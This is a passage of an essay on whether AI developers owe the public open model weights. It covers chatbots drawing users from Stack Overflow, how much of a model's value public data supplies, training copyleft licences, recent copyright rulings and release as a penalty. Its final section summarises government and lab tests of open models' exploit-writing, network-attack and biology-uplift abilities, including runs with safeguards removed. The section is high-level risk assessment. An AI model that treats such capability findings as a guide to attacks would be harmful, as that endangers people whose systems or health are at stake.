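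A beginner who gets a good answer from a chatbot loses nothing at first, and volunteers may be glad to stop explaining the same error message. But people who later have the same question can't find an answer given in a private chat, as they could if it were on Stack Overflow. Beginners who never join the site also never become the experts who answer other people's questions there.

The pattern is less clear on other sites. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a similar site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours to 12.83. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also found that the site had been losing its experts for years. Its highest-rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect.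 *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out any fall larger than 3.4% in the Reddit communities it studied, so the decline on Stack Overflow wasn't universal.

Models can also help the projects that supplied their data. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) follows Korean Wikipedia articles that volunteers expanded with WikiVault, a tool built on a language model. Four weeks after the edit, existing articles were about 2.6 times as long as they would otherwise have been and had roughly twice the views, though the estimate for views is very uncertain. But Williams describes maintainers of free software struggling with large numbers of poor machine-written contributions, and notes that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all use of language models in writing its articles.

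This is good evidence that developers impose costs on Wikimedia and moderately good evidence that chatbots draw people away from some sites. Drawing people away isn't obviously wrong, since Wikipedia did the same to printed encyclopedias and nobody made it compensate *Britannica*. A critic can answer that Wikipedia didn't depend on *Britannica* continuing to publish, whereas AI companies weaken sites that they will want to crawl again. But open weights wouldn't fix this, because Stack Overflow loses a question whether someone takes it to ChatGPT or to an open-weights model such as Kimi K3.

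### How much of a model's value the public supplied

Simmons and Becker both think the size of the return owed depends on the size of the benefit, so it matters how much of a model's value comes from public material. Williams thinks most of it does. The main support is a 2025 paper by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who estimated what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text. By their estimate, this would exceed all the other costs of making a major model, even on assumptions that undervalue the work behind the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. Williams concludes that what happens inside companies like OpenAI is "incidental" by comparison.

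That conclusion relies too heavily on replacement cost, which is good evidence of how much work the public did but not of how much of the model's usefulness came from that work. Commissioning every restaurant review on the web again would cost a fortune, yet the reviews might add very little to a model. People would also have written most of this text anyway.

Another method is to remove an input and see how much value is left. The developer needs the text, the chips and the training methods, and would have no model if any one of them were missing. By this test each input is responsible for all of the value, and the shares add up to 300%.

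The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by imagining the inputs arriving one at a time and averaging what each adds over every possible order. Suppose a model is worth 1 when data, chips and methods are all in place, and 0 if any of them is missing. Whichever comes last adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. But the public's share for its data depends on how one chooses to divide up the inputs. It rises to 1/2 if chips and methods count as a single contribution from the developer, and falls to 1/4 if skilled staff count as a fourth input.

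Adding up each author's contribution doesn't work either, because removing one person's posts barely changes the model, even though it couldn't exist without any posts at all.

Later training makes it even harder to calculate how much of a model's value comes from public data. When Moonshot raised K3's coding score with more reinforcement learning, it was improving abilities that came partly from public code, and nobody can say how much of the score is due to that code. Williams mentions that rival companies train on much the same public data. That is a good reason to think that they all depend on it, but also a reason to attribute the differences between them to something else. Public text may explain why every large model can write decent English, but it doesn't explain why customers pay more for one model than for another.

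In some fields, we can set a rough lower limit on how much a developer has benefited from using others' work without paying. *Dream machine* (2026) lists commercial image and video models whose developers trained them only on licensed material, including one from Getty Images that pays royalties to contributors. A rival that scraped its training images has saved at least what such licences cost. Language models draw on the work of far more people, many of whom have never set a price, so their developers' savings are much harder to estimate.

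These difficulties don't show that the public contributed little, but they do make it harder to argue that open weights are the proportionate return. A company can pay out 40% of its profits, but it can't publish 40% of a working model. Releasing the weights also gives away what investors and staff put in. Anyone who calls that proportionate has to argue that the public contributed nearly everything, or that the developer loses much less from the release than the public gains.

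### Who the creditor is

Under Hart's version of fair play, the duty is owed to the people who cooperated, which for AI training means the contributors. A few of them have received money. Williams estimates the total so far in the low billions of dollars, mostly from Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors and publishers, compared with the trillions that AI companies hope to earn. A working paper from India's government in December 2025 proposed giving copyright holders a share of AI revenue. Bot Populi objects that the money would go only to registered rights-holders and not to the wider information commons. Someone who had answered questions for ten years without registering anything would therefore not be paid.

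The contributors are also unrepresentative of humanity. Henner notes that English Wikipedia's editors are mostly men from North America and Western Europe, and that Wikipedia has about 80,000 articles in Swahili, which 100 million people speak. If developers owe people in proportion to what those people contributed, they owe Swahili speakers very little. An open model that works well in Swahili might do more good than another one in English, but that would be an argument based on need rather than contribution.

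The debt might also be owed to a country's citizens. An opinion piece in Publishers Weekly argues that AI companies owe a debt "to the people" for their data and urges the US Congress to assert a national interest in what Americans have written. It cites as precedents Italy, which requires permission and payment for digital use of national treasures, and New Zealand, where institutions have accepted a responsibility to respect Māori treasures in AI systems. These claims make sense for a painting by Leonardo or a Māori carving, because a particular community looks after it. But an English-language forum has members in dozens of countries, and it isn't clear why their governments should collect on their behalf. The precedents also concern control over how others use the heritage, and open weights would end that control for anything a model had learned to imitate.

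Open weights fit best if developers owe all of humanity. On this view, the contribution that matters is language and culture as a whole, which nobody made alone and everybody inherited. Williams describes culture as a commons in roughly this sense. But everyone benefits from language and culture, including novelists and shopkeepers, so benefiting alone can't give developers a special debt. As with the public-domain books, the debt has to come from something else, such as the scale of the gain or the decision to keep the result private. Those complaints would apply almost as well to a company that had paid for all its training data.

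Future users have contributed nothing yet, but Becker's account can include them, because people who can't return a benefit to their predecessors can pass it on instead, and many authors in the training data are dead. Today's best model will be out of date within a year or two, while a site like Stack Overflow will stay useful as long as people write and check answers there. Someone who cares mainly about future users should therefore probably worry more about Stack Overflow than about the weights of any one model. However, if all the good models were closed and expensive, even an old open one would be valuable.

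Some artists whose work was used for training want no model at all. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) warn in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once AI systems can produce cheap substitutes. Such an illustrator contributed as much as anyone and has more reason than most to complain. Open weights would make things worse, because anyone could train the model further on the illustrator's style and no company could stop them. A return should be something the recipient considers good, so an open model would not settle a debt to this illustrator even if most other contributors were delighted with it.

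The illustrator's claim is better understood as a claim for restitution, or for a say in what happens next, neither of which implies that the weights should be released. The public therefore can't act as a single creditor with one preference, and a defender of open weights has to accept that release would satisfy some contributors' claims at the expense of others'.

### When developers object to distillation

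A popular argument for openness doesn't depend on who is owed a debt. Some AI companies trained on other people's work without asking, and now forbid customers to train competing models on their own models' outputs. Critics say that if it is fair to train on other people's text, it must also be fair to train on text from Claude or ChatGPT.

The companies can reply that their customers agreed to terms of use, whereas most authors posted their work with no contract. But many websites had terms too, and a company that ignored them is in a poor position to insist on its own. The companies can also object that distillation produces a direct competitor, though programmers on Stack Overflow could make the same complaint about chatbots. A better objection is that someone may distil a dangerous ability without the safeguards around it. This doesn't depend on whether anyone has been unfair to the company,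 and it would apply equally if the company had licensed all its data.

So the charge of inconsistency is often correct, but it proves less than people hope. The companies might have been wrong both times, in which case a distiller repeats the wrong. And anyone who thinks that benefiting from others' work creates a debt has to accept that a lab that builds its model from Claude's answers owes something to Anthropic and, through Anthropic, to the authors whose work Claude was trained on.

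The argument also doesn't show that a company owes the public its weights. To be consistent, it could let others train on the answers it sells, much as it crawled pages that authors had already posted. Those authors didn't have to hand over their notes and unpublished drafts. DeepSeek permits distillation and publishes its weights, but it could have permitted distillation without publishing them.

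A company that says copying text harmed nobody, because the authors still have their originals, can't consistently refuse to release its weights on the ground that copying is harmful in itself. It would still have its model after a release. It would lose sales and control over how others use its work, but many authors say that AI companies took those same things from them.

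## Whether licences or courts can require release

A licence can specify a duty that would be vague if it rested on fairness alone. If a programmer shares code on condition that anyone who trains a model on it publishes the weights, nobody has to work out how large the benefit was or who deserves a return. A court might also order release as a penalty for unlawful training. Both approaches depend on copyright law, and so far neither has led to open weights.

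### How copyleft grew

A copyleft licence lets people distribute a program only if they share it on the same terms, and this condition is enforceable through copyright. Someone who distributes the program without meeting the condition has no permission to do so and therefore infringes copyright.

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. In January 2026 the programmer Hong Minhee, in *Histomat of F/OSS*, described its history as a series of gaps that companies exploited and the free-software community then closed:

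| Licence | What companies were doing | What the licence required |
|---|---|---|
| GPLv2 (1991) | Distributing free programs only in compiled form, which people can run but not easily change | Distributors must supply the source code, the text that programmers edit |
| GPLv3 (2007) | Supplying source code but locking the hardware, as TiVo did with its video recorders, so that altered versions wouldn't run | Distributors must also supply what people need to install altered versions |
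| AGPL (2007) | Running altered programs on their own servers and distributing nothing | People who use an altered program over a network must be able to get its source code |

Hong simplifies slightly, since the original 1989 GPL already required distributors to provide source code. Hong sees AI training as the next gap, because companies can train closed models on free code without giving anything back.

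### Hong Minhee's training copyleft

Hong sketches a "Training GPL" with five clauses, the first of which allows anyone to train on the code. Hong wants AI developers to use it, and the usual definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field such as AI. A ban on training might also conflict with the freedom to study a program, as a commenter argued on LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers.

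The second clause requires developers to release the weights of any model trained on the code under a compatible copyleft licence. Hong compares this to supplying source code with a compiled program. The comparison is loose, because a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code, but nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. The licence may also do little to bind people who download the weights, because it relies on copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, though no court has settled the point.

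The third clause requires developers to document their training data. Without this documentation, outsiders can't tell whether the licence applies. According to a proposal published by Debian, which makes a free operating system, nobody can check whether a language model draws on GPL code unless they see its training data.

The fourth clause extends the duty to fine-tuned models, so that a company can't alter an open model slightly and keep the result closed. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes such a model on patients' letters and uses it only internally. The GPL wouldn't require the hospital to release the model, because it applies only when someone distributes a program. Hong's wording has no such limit, so it would cover the hospital's model, which might reproduce parts of the letters once published.

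The fifth clause counts offering a model over a network as distribution. Without it, closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT would be exempt from release. The clause would be unnecessary if training alone triggered release, which suggests that Hong does have the usual limit in mind.

Hong admits that proving that a model learned from certain code is harder than proving that a program contains it, but expects documentation, statistical tests and social pressure to help. However, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of the models it audited fully complied with licence terms, and most of those terms are much easier to meet than a duty to publish weights.

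A bigger difficulty is that a new licence can't change the terms on code that companies already hold. Hong makes a similar argument against blocking crawlers, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic have already collected the code they need. Many projects offer their code under "version 2 or any later version" of the GPL, and the recipient chooses which version applies, so an AI developer could choose an old one with no training clause. The new licence would bind only when programmers adopted it for new work, and the Linux kernel, for example, never moved even to GPLv3.

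### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in more legal detail in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*. Their Contextual Copyleft AI licence would treat a model trained on open-source code as a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one), so the code's copyleft terms would extend to the model. They expect the licence to give programmers more control, encourage open models and discourage "openwashing", in which companies advertise a model as open while keeping important parts closed.

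Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI* describes a proposal that would require developers to publish the model's architecture and training data. This goes further than Hong, who asks only for an account of the data. It would also be harder to obey, because much of a large model's training data belongs to other people and the developer may have no right to publish it. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) warns that strong copyleft may require developers to share more than the law allows.

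Shanklin and colleagues also accept that open models are easier to misuse than ordinary open software. The preprint concludes that this makes additional regulation necessary, and the journal version, *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026), calls such regulation "essential". The main examples in Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* are deceptive and manipulative uses, which are less extreme than a biological attack. The concession is still important because Shanklin and colleagues want a duty to release, yet they think the licence is justified only if something other than the licence controls the danger.

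The risk of misuse is hard to control through the licence. A clause against dangerous uses would conflict with the open source definition, just as a ban on training would. If the licence exempted dangerous models from release, someone would have to decide which models qualify, which is difficult when a large free-software project can have thousands of copyright holders.

Suppose a regulator forbids a company to publish the weights of a model that can design pathogens. Under GPLv3, anyone who can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal duties may not distribute the program at all. If a training copyleft kept that rule and also counted network service as distribution, the company would have to stop offering the model even to customers it supervises. That would be safe, but it would leave the public with no access. A new licence could drop the rule, but it would then need to specify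 what the company owes instead.

### When training needs no permission

Both proposals face the same legal obstacle. An author can attach conditions only to acts that need the author's permission, so if the law lets developers train on published code without asking, they can ignore a licence condition on training.

Training differs from the earlier gaps in the GPL because it may not require the copyright holder's permission. TiVo needed permission to copy free software into every recorder it sold, so a later licence could add a condition to that permission. Hong concedes that a competent lawyer could argue that training creates no derived work, and blames inadequate law. A licence can't fix that problem because it relies on the same law. Shanklin and colleagues accept this limit, and regard their licence as feasible in the United States only if training on open-source code is not fair use,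 the American exception for certain unlicensed uses.

Creative Commons' share-alike licence, which covers Wikipedia, states that its terms don't apply where a copyright exception allows the use. In *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) examine the effect of this in the European Union, where a 2019 directive created two exceptions for text and data mining. Both allow automated analysis of works that the user can lawfully access. One covers scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. The other covers everyone, including companies, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right.

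Under the second exception, copyleft authors could reserve their rights and then license the work to any developer who agrees to share the trained model. Szkalej and Senftleben consider this legally workable, though Creative Commons would have to rewrite its licences, and some of its supporters dislike using copyright to block an exception that benefits users. The research exception would still apply. Commercial developers could also decline the licence and train on other works, which would respect the author's wishes without producing an open model.

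The European exceptions may not cover generative AI. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, argue that they don't, because data mining extracts knowledge from works while generative training produces new material that resembles them. If they are right, developers need permission and authors can set conditions. But the directive defines mining broadly, as analysis that generates information "which includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations", and Szkalej and Senftleben note that the EU's AI Act treats the exceptions as relevant to generative models. Szkalej and Senftleben's reading seems safer until the EU's highest court decides.

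Programmers could instead make people accept a contract by clicking "I agree" before they download the code. Another LWN commenter pointed out that free-software developers have traditionally avoided such agreements. A developer who found the same code on another site without clicking might not be bound by the contract.

### What the courts have decided

The two most important legal issues are whether training needs permission and whether the finished weights contain copies of the works. If the weights do contain copies, the developer may need permission to distribute or offer the model even where the training was lawful.

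| Case | Court | Was the training lawful? | Do the weights contain copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | US district court, June 2025 | Yes, but keeping a pirated library was not | Not decided |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | US district court, June 2025 | Yes, on the evidence presented | Not decided |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | US appeals court, September 2026 | No | Not decided |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 2025 | Not decided | No |
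| *GEMA v. Suno* | Munich regional court, July 2026 | No | Yes, for the songs in the case |

American law was still unsettled on 5 November 2026, according to Lachlan Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the Anthropic and Meta rulings both concerned books and depended on the evidence in each case. Neither ruling gives all developers a right to train on whatever they like.

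*Ross* is the first American appeal ruling on AI training. Ross Intelligence built a search tool to rival Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and trained it on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

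Even on a broad reading, *Ross* helps publishers more than programmers, because people who give their code away have no licence fees to lose. Programmers can reply that licence conditions have economic value too, which a US appeals court accepted in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about open-source software. But according to Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025), no court has held that a model must be licensed under the GPL because its developer trained it on GPL code. In the nearest American case, over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on open-source licences go ahead.

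European courts disagree about what weights contain. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal won't resolve every British question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). Britain's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research.

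The Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about Suno, an American company whose model generates music. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, sued Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy of the music. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training, storing them in the model and offering the model to the public, and through the songs the model generated. It also applied American fair use law to the training and found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the music. The same court had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in 2025.

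The two courts considered different models and different evidence, so both could be right about the facts. A model may memorise a famous song that appears thousands of times in its training data but keep nothing recognisable of an obscure photograph. The claim that weights contain copies may therefore be true of some models and false of others.

The Munich approach could give copyleft authors a claim even where training needs no permission, because distributing a model that stores a GPL program also distributes the program. But the same reasoning makes open weights legally riskier. Anyone who publishes them also distributes every novel and song the model has memorised, which gives novelists and songwriters a reason to stop the release.

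### Release as a penalty

Some critics of AI companies want courts to put unlawfully trained models in the public domain. The company would lose exclusive control of what it gained, and everyone would benefit from the work it took. The proposal appeals most to people who think damages are too small to deter anyone. Even Anthropic's settlement with book authors and publishers, which Mills says a judge approved in July 2026, may look affordable to a company that expects to earn far more from its models.

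"Public domain" is a misleading name for this penalty. Claude's weights are unavailable because Anthropic keeps them secret, and they may have no copyright to remove. A court would have to order the company to publish them, which is much more drastic than cancelling a copyright.

The main remedies in American copyright law are money, orders to stop infringing, and the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. It would be strange to call publishing an infringing copy reasonable, even if a lawyer might argue that publication is a kind of disposition. The German remedies were also conventional. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages and may not produce close imitations of the six songs without permission.

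The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models and algorithms. In 2021 it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent. These were privacy and consumer cases, but the *New York Times* also asked the court to order the destruction of models in its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

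The Everalbum case shows why release would be a bad general penalty. The company had used people's faces without proper permission, and publishing its models would have let anyone else do the same. It would also have made deletion useless as a remedy, because nobody can recall published weights.

Deletion wastes a useful model and leaves the public with nothing, so a defender could argue that release is better. But damages also avoid that waste, and they go to the people whose work the company took. The effects of release also bear no relation to how serious the offence was. If two companies broke the law in the same way, one might have to give away a harmless poetry model of little value, while the other had to publish a model that attackers could use for cyberattacks.

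Release makes more sense as a remedy for breaking a valid training copyleft. The programmers shared their code in exchange for open weights, so an order to release the weights would give them what they were promised. But a large model almost always contains other people's work as well.

### A model with 1% copyleft code

Suppose a company trains a closed model on 5 trillion tokens, of which 1%, or 50 billion, are code under a licence like Hong's. The other 99% are books, forum posts and a news archive that the company paid for. This mixture is realistic, since *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found copyleft code in the training data of several early coding models. InCoder was the only model it found whose developers had tried to exclude such code.

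If training needs no permission, the programmers whose code was used can't demand the weights, whether their code is 1% of the data or all of it.

If training does need permission, Hong's licence applies to the whole model, even if the company trained on only one file under that licence. Hong compares mixed training data to programs that combine GPL code with other code, a problem that programmers have largely learned to handle. But a program usually stops working without a component it depends on, whereas this model would probably just write somewhat worse code without the 1%. The company also can't release only the part that the programmers contributed, because no separate 1% of the weights corresponds to their code. Weaker copyleft licences, which cover only the modified parts of a work, would be hard to apply.

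The company may also be unable to comply with all its licences and contracts at once. The news publisher's contract might forbid releasing a model trained on its archive. Some of the code might be under a different copyleft licence with its own terms for the weights, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists mixtures of copyleft families among the unresolved legal conflicts.

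Suppose instead that training is lawful but the model has memorised a 300-line function and reproduces it on request. The function's author would have a good claim about it. If a court followed the Munich court's example, it would probably order the company to stop the model from reproducing the function, and leave the rest of the model alone.

At the other extreme, mjbommar's *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes a tiny model, with 5 million weights, trained to memorise and reproduce the 1994 source code of the Linux kernel. The model is little more than an unusual way of storing the program, so it is hard to see why the GPL shouldn't apply to it. This is very different from a model that has memorised one function and whose training data is 1% copyleft code.

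Even if the programmers win on every point, the company can usually choose between meeting the licence and no longer using their code. If its closed model earns a lot of money, it will probably pay damages and train a replacement without the 1%. The programmers would keep their work out of a closed model, which some of them would welcome, but nobody would get open weights. That might change if so many programmers adopted the licence that no company could build a good coding model without their new work.

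## How released weights could enable catastrophic misuse

A developer could accept that it owes the public a great deal and still refuse to publish a model because it is too dangerous. The first half of the misuse argument defends that refusal with three premises:

1. Some models give real help to people who want to cause mass harm.
2. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, close their accounts or repair the safeguards.
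3. Nobody can undo a release.

If these are all true, publishing such a model gives an unknown number of strangers a lasting means of doing harm. Withholding it may not prevent the harm, because those strangers might find a similar model elsewhere.

The first premise is the hardest to establish. "Real help" has to mean that people can do something they otherwise couldn't, or do it much faster or more often, because even a chemistry textbook helps a poisoner a little, and nobody wants to ban it. A high test score doesn't prove that a model gives real help, since the test may leave out the hardest part of an attack. Trials in which people use the model are stronger evidence, and a documented attack would be stronger still.

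### Cyber ability in government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for someone with more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

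A real attack needs many steps in the right order, so AISI also builds simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI concludes that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Two models are a small sample for inferring a trend, but the estimate is close to Barry's six to seven months.

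The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these on the network, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts.

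The American assessment used different tests and reached nearly the same result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. The model is given a version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that has a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws and 16 possible achievements, from crashing the program to taking full control, and the score is the percentage of achievements reached. The other test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles from a university's training site.

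| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, limited access | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the three closed models without their outer layer of safeguards, so their scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. In August 2026, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, well ahead of GLM-5.2.

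ExploitBench tests models on known flaws, which real attackers can also exploit, so it is less artificial than it may look. Many organisations take weeks to install a patch, and an attacker who can turn a published patch into a working exploit can use it against all of them in the meantime.

### GLM-5.3

AISI said in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

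*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero.

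Four successes in a hundred wouldn't prove much alone, but a less formal experiment is more impressive. One of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. However, the researcher worked in security, and so knew what to ask for and could recognise success.

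Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people think a cheap open rival is dangerous, so its findings should be checked against other evidence. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment of 17 September in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it still trails the leading models. In November, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute had found GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code to be more than twice its predecessor's. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable therefore looks sound, though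 the evidence that it nearly matches Mythos Preview comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

A catastrophic attack takes more than a working exploit. To shut down a region's hospitals, an attacker must get into many networks, stay unnoticed and know which systems matter. But few people can write good exploits, which limits how many groups can attempt such an attack. GLM-5.3 would probably be most useful to a group that knows how to run an operation but lacks exploit writers. The evidence that it could turn a beginner into a serious attacker is weaker, because none of these tests had beginners use it. However, a model that can work alone for a day requires less of its user than earlier models did.

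### Biology at the computer and in the laboratory

A biological attack would require physical work, so a model's answers to biology questions are a poor guide to the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes two early trials that compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

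OpenAI used another method in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI counted these results among its reasons for releasing the weights.

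Open models should be tested in altered form, because an attacker can use an altered version. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, so its assessment may understate what an attacker could get from the model. But OpenAI's result covers only one model, compared with others from mid-2025, so it is not evidence that models as capable as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 are safe.

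*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of practical laboratory work, held that same summer. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

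Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate about three-quarters lower with models to one 2.6 times as high.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after the trial. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

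One explanation for the poor completion rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practising. A model can't easily pass this on in text, so people who accept this explanation expect better models to make little difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the explanation against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. The others had often gone wrong because a model gave them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been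 as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original figures imply.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who received bad advice might have failed in the laboratory anyway. But they also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as evidence that today's models are harmless. This applies to open models too, because the best of them now trail closed models by months and the trial is more than a year old.

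Models already help a lot with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

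A small trial in November 2026 involved an open-weight model. Before releasing its own model, Beam, the company Reflection gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, and asked all twenty to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The novices did no laboratory work, and graders scored their plans against 14 requirements for a workable plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

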